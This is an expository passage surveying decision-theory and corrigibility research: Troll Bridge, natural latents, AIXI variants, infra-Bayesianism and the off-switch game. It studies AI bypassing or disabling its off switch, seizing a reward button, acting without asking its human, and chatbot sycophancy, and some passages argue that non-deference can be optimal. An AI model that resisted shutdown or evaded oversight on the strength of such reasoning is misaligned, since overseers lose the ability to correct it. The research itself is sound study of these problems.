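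Probabilities do not solve the problem by themselves. The expected value of taking the 10 depends on what happens given that the agent takes it. If the agent is certain that it won't, calculating this means dividing zero by zero. Some uncertainty about the hardware would make the calculation possible, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It always goes left because it associates going right with being broken, and so expects going right to be disastrous. Uncertainty about the situation may not help either, since an agent that is 95 percent sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously about that case.

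The usual remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally act at random. An agent that repeatedly faces the two bills will then sometimes take each one and learn what it pays. Once it has learned, an agent that explores in 2 percent of rounds by tossing a coin takes the $5 in 1 percent of rounds and averages $9.95 per round. The agent must be unable to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

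Exploration loses only five cents a round here, but it would do far more harm if one of the options were dangerous. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent occasionally steals at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or think a single anomaly worth punishing, so stealing appears beneficial. But if the agent made stealing its regular policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and refuse to hire it. An action taken at random may therefore have different results from the same action taken predictably.

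### Troll Bridge

Another remedy is the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it becomes certain it will not take. A consistent agent therefore can't prove in advance what it will do, and the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem no longer works. Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* shows how the rule can lead to a different mistake. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

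An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. The agent assigns probabilities and is certain of everything it can prove. It follows the chicken rule, which requires it to take any option it gives a probability of zero. Otherwise, it picks the option with the higher expected value. A troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent will lose 10, if, and only if, the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which here means crossing because of the chicken rule.

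The agent then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. Because of the proof, I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so I can't be crossing for the expected value.
3. I must be crossing because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make it true that crossing leads to an explosion.

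By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it takes the stream. It would do the same if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point. An agent that weighed the risks would cross if it thought its own reasoning was probably sound, but this agent's proof makes it certain of the explosion, so using probabilities does not help.

Random exploration does not help either if the troll counts it as a dumb reason and blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring. Demski says that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then discover the argument and stop. This claim is less secure because the essay omits the proof. *passing troll bridge* calls the argument for logical inductors "rather sketchy" and reports that such an agent might be able to cross after all.

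A commenter on Demski's essay thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane. The agent would cross the bridge only if it could prove that crossing was a good idea, which would mean proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should stay off the bridge. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that it is insane. A player who assumes that anyone making the move must be a lunatic who will play the rest of the game badly might reject a good move only because they never make it.

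The example is contrived, and Demski does not rank it high among practical dangers. An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can cross if its initial expectations are high enough. Still, Troll Bridge is a serious objection to the chicken rule as a general theory of choice. Dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Both problems arise because the agent treats its own action as evidence about itself, which it can do whether or not its predictions are certain.

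### Natural latents that are only approximate

Alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell have studied what happens when an exact relationship between variables becomes approximate. They use natural latents to work out when two agents with different models of the world can translate each other's concepts. A latent is a variable that helps explain observations but is not directly observed itself. It is natural for two observations if it meets two conditions. Once someone knows the latent, neither observation gives any more information about the other. Once someone knows either observation, the other gives no more information about the latent.

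For example, suppose two newspapers print the same date but choose their stories independently. The date is a natural latent. So is the date combined with a coin toss that neither newspaper reports, because the newspapers give no information about the coin. Readers can work out the date from either newspaper, so the date alone is a deterministic natural latent. They can't work out the coin toss, so the combination is a stochastic natural latent, which becomes deterministic if the coin is dropped.

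When the two conditions hold exactly, any stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one in this way. But *Natural Latents* (2025) notes that in the cases of practical interest, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Researchers measure the errors in bits. One error is the information that the observations still share once the latent is known. For a stochastic latent, the other two are the information that each observation adds about the latent once the other observation is known. For a deterministic latent, they are the uncertainty about the latent that remains given each observation alone. The question is whether small errors in a stochastic latent guarantee that a deterministic one with small errors exists.

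In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that the existence of a stochastic natural latent implies the existence of a deterministic one, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood later found that one step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* examined simple candidates for the deterministic latent, such as one that never varies or one that copies an observation. These candidates exist for any pair of observations, but their errors depend only on that pair, so a better stochastic latent does not reduce them.

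Lorell spent about a month using language models to find a new proof and write it in Lean, and published it in August 2026 in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The proof covers any two observations that each have finitely many possible values. It shows that for every stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the stochastic latent's three errors. A commenter who had independently formalized the conjecture without AI used Lorell's files to prove their own version too.

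The failed proof would have given a factor of 9. With a factor of 1,771, if the stochastic errors total 0.0001 bits, the deterministic errors are guaranteed only to total at most about 0.18 bits. For two yes-or-no observations, a constant latent already has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the theorem improves on that only if the stochastic errors total less than about 0.0006 bits. Contributors to the discussion soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96, and one reported that it cannot be lower than 1.948. Another extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number.

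One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would leave the observations sharing no more information than the stochastic one did. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. One observation is a fair coin toss and the other is an imperfect copy of it. The stochastic latent reveals the toss at random 1 percent of the time and is otherwise blank, so it removes 1 percent of the information that the observations share. A deterministic latent that is always blank removes none, so it does not qualify. The best deterministic latent that qualifies is the toss itself, and its other errors are 100 times as large as the stochastic latent's. If the stochastic latent revealed the toss only 0.1 percent of the time, those errors would be 1,000 times as large, so no fixed factor can bound the ratio. But if the deterministic latent may leave any fixed amount more shared information,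 however small, the blank one qualifies whenever the stochastic latent reveals the toss rarely enough, and the ratio in this example no longer grows without limit.

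## The boundary between agent and world

In Demski and Garrabrant's illustration, Alexei plays a video game, and nothing in the game can affect him. AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. Most attempts to put the agent inside the world begin by changing AIXI's formula.

### The formula

At each step AIXI sends out an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Suppose it has reached step k and will stop after step m. It chooses

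aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world, a complete rule that takes in AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight. W is the total weight of the programs that produce a given course of events, including everything AIXI has seen so far. AIXI learns by excluding programs that get the past wrong.

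The first line represents AIXI's planning. Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards that might arrive at one step, and each max picks the best action at one step. They alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The "arg" means the formula returns the best action, not its score.

Suppose one step remains, AIXI can go left or right, and only two programs match its history so far. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. A 12-bit program gives 0 for left and 5 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the normalized weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 1 for right, so AIXI goes right. The actual sum covers infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out.

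### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected reward when environments are averaged using its own weights, but Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial because it is essentially the definition of AIXI. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) restates a stronger theorem. If some policy can learn to do as well as possible in every environment of a class, then a version of AIXI that considers that class will learn to do so too. The condition fails when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one door leads to lasting reward and the other to none, but the doors are swapped in another possible world. No policy can be sure of ending up behind the right door in both worlds.

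The weights also depend on the choice of U, which is in effect a choice of programming language. This matters little for prediction, because a different language changes the error bounds only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an unlucky choice can lead AIXI to misbehave drastically. In some languages, the shortest programs might punish every action but one forever, so AIXI would never test the others. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy, even one of doing nothing, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

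The known guarantees about AIXI's predictions need weaker assumptions than those about its actions. If a 1,000-bit program describes a rival method of prediction, AIXI's total loss will never exceed the rival's by more than about 1,000 bits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this holds even if no program describes the world. The known results about AIXI's actions all assume realizability, which means that some program does.

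### What the boundary leaves out

The Cartesian boundary enters AIXI's formula in two places. The first is U(q, a₁…aₘ), where actions go into the program and only observations and rewards come out. No program can alter how AIXI picks its next action, so every later max assumes that AIXI will still be running and will still choose the best action. The second is the list of programs. Every q is computable and AIXI is not, so none of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI itself.

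Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room earns 10 points, but half the time the radiation makes the robot smash equipment instead, which loses 50 points. Entering such a room is worth −20 points on average. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would learn that smashing is bad, plan not to smash anything, expect 10 points and go in. It would do this however often the plan failed, because AIXI plans its future actions and does not predict them. If the radiation damaged its wheels instead, the robot would learn to stay out, because the wheels are on the world's side of the boundary and a program can describe how they fail.

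Wyeth and Marcus Hutter devised a patch called hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates what it would have done in the past and treats any difference from what actually happened as caused by the world.

The danger in the diamond example is that AIXI seizes the engineers' reward button. This is a different kind of problem, because AIXI can represent seizing the button as a plan. The mistake is the designers' assumption that the number on the reward channel is their own judgement.

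Demski and Garrabrant consider building the button into the agent, as a box that watches events and issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box still has a motive to take control of it. They find a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey more promising. In it, the agent uses the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan. This includes any plan to hack the box, and there is no reason for such a plan to score highly. The designers still have to specify which outcomes the box should score highly.

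### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Realizability fails for an embedded agent because an exact model of the world would have to include the agent and its model of the world, and so on.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a predictor of coin flips. The predictor assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it therefore assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at one half, which is the best prediction a fixed bias can give.

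Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After ten runs there have been 341 heads and 682 tails, and the predictor gives heads a probability of one third. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. The predictor's estimate takes 341 of them to return to one half, and it reaches two thirds just as a run of 2,048 tails begins. The estimate keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, however many flips there are.

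A commenter on Gelb's essay asked whether an agent must be able to run the true hypothesis to learn it. Suppose a hidden rule reports either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can identify the rule by submitting a network of 100 points that are all connected to each other, since the answer will be 100 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

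### Stable misbehaviour from a wrong model

An agent that acts on a wrong model shapes the evidence it receives. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies this using Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. In such an equilibrium, the agent adopts whichever of its available models best fits the data its behaviour produces, and that behaviour is optimal under the model it adopts.

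Their main example is a chatbot that can either flatter users or correct them. Let s be the probability that users approve of a flattering answer, and h the probability that they approve of an honest one. The chatbot's model has only one number, θ. It assumes that flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who usually like both. If it flatters in a fraction f of its answers, the best-fitting value is

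θ = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

and it prefers flattery whenever θ is above one half.

Suppose s is 0.6 and h is 0.8, so honesty is the better policy. A chatbot that always flatters learns that θ is 0.6, predicts that honesty would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and keeps flattering. A chatbot that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. Random exploration, which helps in the five-and-ten problem, is not enough here. If the flatterer answers honestly a tenth of the time, users approve of 80 percent of those answers, but θ falls only to 0.56. The chatbot would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time before it predicted more approval for honesty than for flattery.

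With a correct model, the chatbot would choose honesty whenever h is greater than s. But with this model, honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if h is above one half and s is below it. If both are below one half, the chatbot never settles on either answer, because whichever one it gives does worse than expected and makes the other look better.

Xu and colleagues report matching patterns in experiments with six families of language models, and describe failures such as sycophancy as "structural necessities". The theorem does not show that these failures are necessary, because it covers only agents with this particular model. An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately and sometimes tried each answer would discover that honesty works better. The result is a good reason to examine what a system's model can represent as well as what the system is rewarded for.

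### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), responds to the failure of realizability by changing what counts as a hypothesis. An agent that cannot learn the whole world may still learn some of its properties, for example that every other bit is 0. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with some property. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest, without guessing which distribution is true.

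Gelb describes a bet in which this helps. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and a predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A player may then bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian player who assumes that the choice of bet has no influence on the answer expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega foresees the player's bets and, whenever it can, asks a question the player will get wrong. The player wins only if they would answer both questions correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so they lose an average of 47.5 cents a round.

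An infra-Bayesian player allows for every way Omega might choose the question and declines to bet because the worst-case payoff is negative. A Bayesian who gave some weight to the true description of Omega would eventually decline too, but Omega may be too complex for the player to model.

Updating takes more care than in the Bayesian case. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two rules sets its reward, and it doesn't know which. Under the copy rule, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the reversal rule, the reward is 0.5 for any answer if the coin shows tails, but if it shows heads, the reward is 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Evaluated before the toss, always saying "tails" guarantees an average reward of 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25.

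But once the coin shows heads, either answer could yield 0, so the agent seems to have no reason to keep to its plan. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore remembers that the tails case contributed 0.5 to its average under the copy rule and 0.25 under the reversal rule. With these amounts included, saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" still guarantees 0.25.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how quickly such an agent can learn in cases like that of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe objects fairly well, but people's behaviour fits only a range of possibilities and may depend on what the robot did before. The analysis allows any behaviour within this range, including the worst for the robot. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the bound on the robot's total shortfall from the best reward it could have guaranteed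 grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes therefore halve the bound on the average shortfall, whereas the previous bound required eight times as many.

This weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, since at least one of the agent's models must still be true of the world. A vague model is more likely to be true than an exact one, but it supports weaker guarantees. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match their bound.

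Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They tested it on a choice between two levers. The first gave a point 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. In risky worlds, the first lever also had a small chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the share at 1 percent had a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs. The rate was 4 percent both for the infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the world being risky, and for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

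When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. This means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse lever almost every time. The risky-world comparison also depends on an extremely bad prior. The reported results imply that pulling a trapped lever loses 9.6 points on average compared with the other one, while pulling the same lever in a safe world gains 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which lever gave more points would therefore avoid the potentially trapped one if it thought the risk was above 4 percent.

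### Joint AIXI

A more direct way to put AIXI inside the world is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, because AIXI is uncomputable and none of the programs it considers could generate its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that it fails in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

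Joint AIXI uses the simplicity-weighted mixture of programs to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that it has taken the action and updates on this as it would on any other evidence, so programs that gave the action a higher probability gain weight. In ordinary AIXI, an action is not evidence about which program is true.

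No hypothesis accounts for joint AIXI's own actions, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. Their example is a very simple world that returns whatever bit the agent sends. Ordinary AIXI learns this world whatever actions it takes, because the copying rule is one of its programs. But on some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match its action. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

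The result depends on a mixture whose probabilities for 0 and 1 as the next bit can add up to less than 1. This happens because some programs stop producing output. Suppose joint AIXI gives the matching bit a probability of 0.7 and the other bit 0.01. The remaining 0.29 is the probability that no bit comes. Normalizing the mixture divides each bit's probability by their total, 0.71, which raises 0.7 to about 0.99.

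Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic computable world that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. So the original version has trouble with the copying world because it keeps assigning significant probability to the world being about to stop, not because it predicts the wrong bit.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to worlds with randomness, but the question is still open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI fails on the actions it would choose for itself, since it might never produce the sequence that makes it fail. They have therefore shown that one of AIXI's guarantees does not carry over to the unnormalized version, which is weaker than showing that joint AIXI behaves badly.

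### Other ways to put AIXI inside the world

Reflective AIXI restores realizability by enlarging the set of hypotheses the agent considers. Each hypothesis is a program that can consult a reflective oracle, the randomizing device that lets programs reason about one another without contradiction. The agent can compute its own choices with the same oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it or other agents like it.

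Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that groups of agents using such oracles come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium if they act by Thompson sampling. Each agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A program can approximate it with ever better estimates, and no one has shown this for exact AIXI. But reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

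Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps one mixture over worlds and another over policies, and uses the second to predict its own behaviour. It plans only one step ahead, taking the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted. In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, provided that it satisfies a condition they call "sensible off-policy". Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and describes a case in which it fails. An agent on an island is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach the next island. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 40 percent chance of choosing to swim once it is in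 the water, it stays and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim and assumes that it will.

Yet the robot at the disaster site needs to be able to doubt its own future actions. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms. Wyeth proposed an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which combines this kind of self-prediction with reflective oracles, and tried to prove that it is nearly optimal if it trusts itself enough. Wyeth has since marked that theorem as broken.

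Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also combine self-prediction with reflective oracles, and apply them to groups of agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. Because simpler universes have more weight, the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it. If two unrelated agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of one takes nearly 1,000 fewer bits to describe than a universe with both, so it has nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight.

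The agent can therefore treat its own cooperation as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. Unlike FairBot, two copies of the agent can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. Realizability makes those beliefs accurate about what happens, but not necessarily about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

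Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is some of the bits in the memory of the computer that runs the universe, so nothing protects it from the rest of the universe. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model defines intelligence through a designer who looks at the universe from outside and chooses which agent to put in it. An embedded agent cannot look at the universe from outside. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

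| Version | What it gains | What it gives up or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Its own actions count as evidence | AIXI's guarantee of learning whatever the actions |
| Reflective AIXI | Its worlds can contain agents as powerful as itself | Computable hypotheses, since all of them use an oracle |
| Self-AIXI | It learns how it behaves | Certainty that it will carry out its plans |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | It can cooperate with similar agents | A guarantee that holds whatever its beliefs |
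| Space-time embedding | It has no boundary at all | A way for the agent to judge its choices from inside |

The four versions of AIXI all need unlimited computing power, so none could fit inside a world like ours. Wyeth thinks they are still worth studying because some problems, such as the world corrupting the agent's code, have little to do with limits on computing. But Wyeth no longer expects AIXI theory to explain how an agent should use limited computing power, since an agent as powerful as AIXI would never need a calculator or scratch paper.

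Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI never has to switch between rough, partly contradictory models the way a real agent does, so it solves a different problem. They do not object to a theory merely because nobody can run the agent it describes.

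## A rational and fully informed human: the off-switch game

The off-switch game has only one robot, one human and one decision, so it is easy to change one assumption and calculate the effect, which is hard to do with AIXI. Since 2016, researchers have relaxed most of the game's assumptions one at a time. In the original theorem, the human is rational and fully informed, and the robot never gains by blocking its off switch.

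### The incentive to defer

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, which bypasses her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff.

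Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action proceed. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. This value is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0, and Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is positive.

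The proof works because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half as much as acting, and a robot that expected its action to do good would have an incentive to protect its switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p > 1/2 and −10 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability q in either case. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, with one probability for the robot's belief and one for the human's rationality.

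Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). Waiting is worth 10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 10(p − q). Waiting is better when

p − q > 2p − 1, or q < 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Waiting, no human error | Waiting, 5% error | Waiting, 20% error | Waiting, 40% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
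| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. At 60 percent confidence it tolerates a human error rate of up to 40 percent, but at 90 percent confidence it tolerates only 10 percent. A robot that is certain defers only to a perfect human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

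People usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a human whose chance of error is 1/(1 + e^(|U|/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β makes her wrong 10 percent of the time about an action worth +10 or −10, she is wrong about 44 percent of the time when the stakes are 1, and about 1 percent when they are 20. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

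Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′(U) measures how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her decisions depend on U. For lightning the first term is zero.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the normal distribution and this particular formula for errors. They reduce the robot's choice to five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when the harm she would prevent is greater than the benefit she would wrongly block, with each weighted by its probability.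 (The printed theorem has a wrong subscript, but the proof gives this rule.)

The rule shows how much the 1 − p threshold depends on equal stakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 99 percent and −500 with probability 1 percent, and the human blocks 20 percent of good actions and 90 percent of bad ones. Acting has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, and waiting has an expected value of 7.92 − 0.5 = 7.42. The robot should therefore defer, even though it is 99 percent confident that the action is good and the human is wrong far more often than it is.

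Wängberg and colleagues say their analysis covers any pattern of human error, but a formula based on five averages is not always exact. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19, equally often, and the human blocks 40 percent of those worth 1 and none of those worth 19. She then allows 80 percent of good actions. Good actions are worth 10 on average, so the formula values waiting at 8 when the action is good. The true value is 9.8, because the good actions she blocks are all worth only 1. The formula is exact only if her chance of error does not depend on how good or how bad the action is.

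### Faulty payoffs, costly questions and repeated decisions

In 2018 Ryan Carey dropped the assumption that the robot and the human have exactly the same payoffs. If the programmers forgot to include injuries in the robot's reward function, the robot could be certain that a plan is worth +10 when the plan would injure someone and is really worth −10. If the robot allows a 1 percent chance of human error, it values waiting for the human's decision at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it bypasses her. If it sees her reach for the switch, it will conclude that she is making a mistake, so the programming error that makes correction necessary also removes the robot's reason to accept it.

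MIRI's announcement of Carey's work, *New paper*, calls for research on systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a guarantee might depend only on one small, verified module working correctly, whereas the off-switch theorem requires the robot's entire prior or reward function to be right.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three other assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the broader framework behind the game, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward while learning what that reward is. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Freedman and Gleave found that minor changes to any of the three assumptions can produce an agent that is not corrigible.

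If the human is rational and the robot is 90 percent confident, waiting for her answer is worth 9 and acting without it is worth 8, so the robot stops asking if a question lowers the payoff by more than 1. In general, it asks a rational human only if the harm she would prevent, averaged over its beliefs, exceeds the loss from asking.

If the robot's beliefs are accurate, however, this failure is limited, because the expected harm from acting without asking is never more than the loss from asking. If asking reduces utility by 0.2, the robot will not ask about a 1 percent chance of losing 10, but it will ask about a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, because behaviour that is nearly corrigible may still prevent the worst outcomes. The limit partly supports this idea, but it does not apply when the robot's beliefs are wrong,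 as in Carey's kind of error.

Longer interactions cause a different problem, because the robot can learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game makes the human's decision the only source of information about U. Suppose a robot is 60 percent confident that an action is good, the human errs 10 percent of the time, and a test would reveal U. Deferring to her is worth 5, but the robot can expect 6 if it disables the switch, runs the test and acts only if the result is good. Even without a test, a robot that learns from many past decisions will become more confident about similar actions, and so less tolerant of human error.

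### When the AI knows something the human does not

The studies discussed so far assume that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps her perfectly rational but lets her and the AI each see only part of the situation. The two still have the same payoffs, the AI can still ask her without penalty, and the game still lasts one round. Even so, the best policy sometimes has the AI act without asking.

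Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
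|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the human blocks it. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when code is modern. The human again blocks on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0. The payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. By acting on its own, the AI gains the 3 points the human would have given up because she could not rule out a crash.

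The AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, as in the original game, and it never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows. But Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more or the AI less can reduce deference rather than increase it.

For the first, they change the game so that the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

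| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, even when both do better as a result. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait for her decision. She allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, she can also allow type B code on version 1.1, where it is worth 3. But a human who allows code on 1.1 and 2.0 and blocks it on 1.0 makes the wrong choice about type A code on both 1.0 and 1.1. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always waited.

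In the second example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The AI's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An AI that can count the bugs waits when there are few or some, because a novice will accept its help and an expert will decline. It acts at once when there are many, since both novices and experts benefit. Its average payoff is 11/6. An AI that can't tell "some" from "many" should act at once in both cases and wait only when there are few, so it waits less often even though it knows less. Its average payoff is 5/3.

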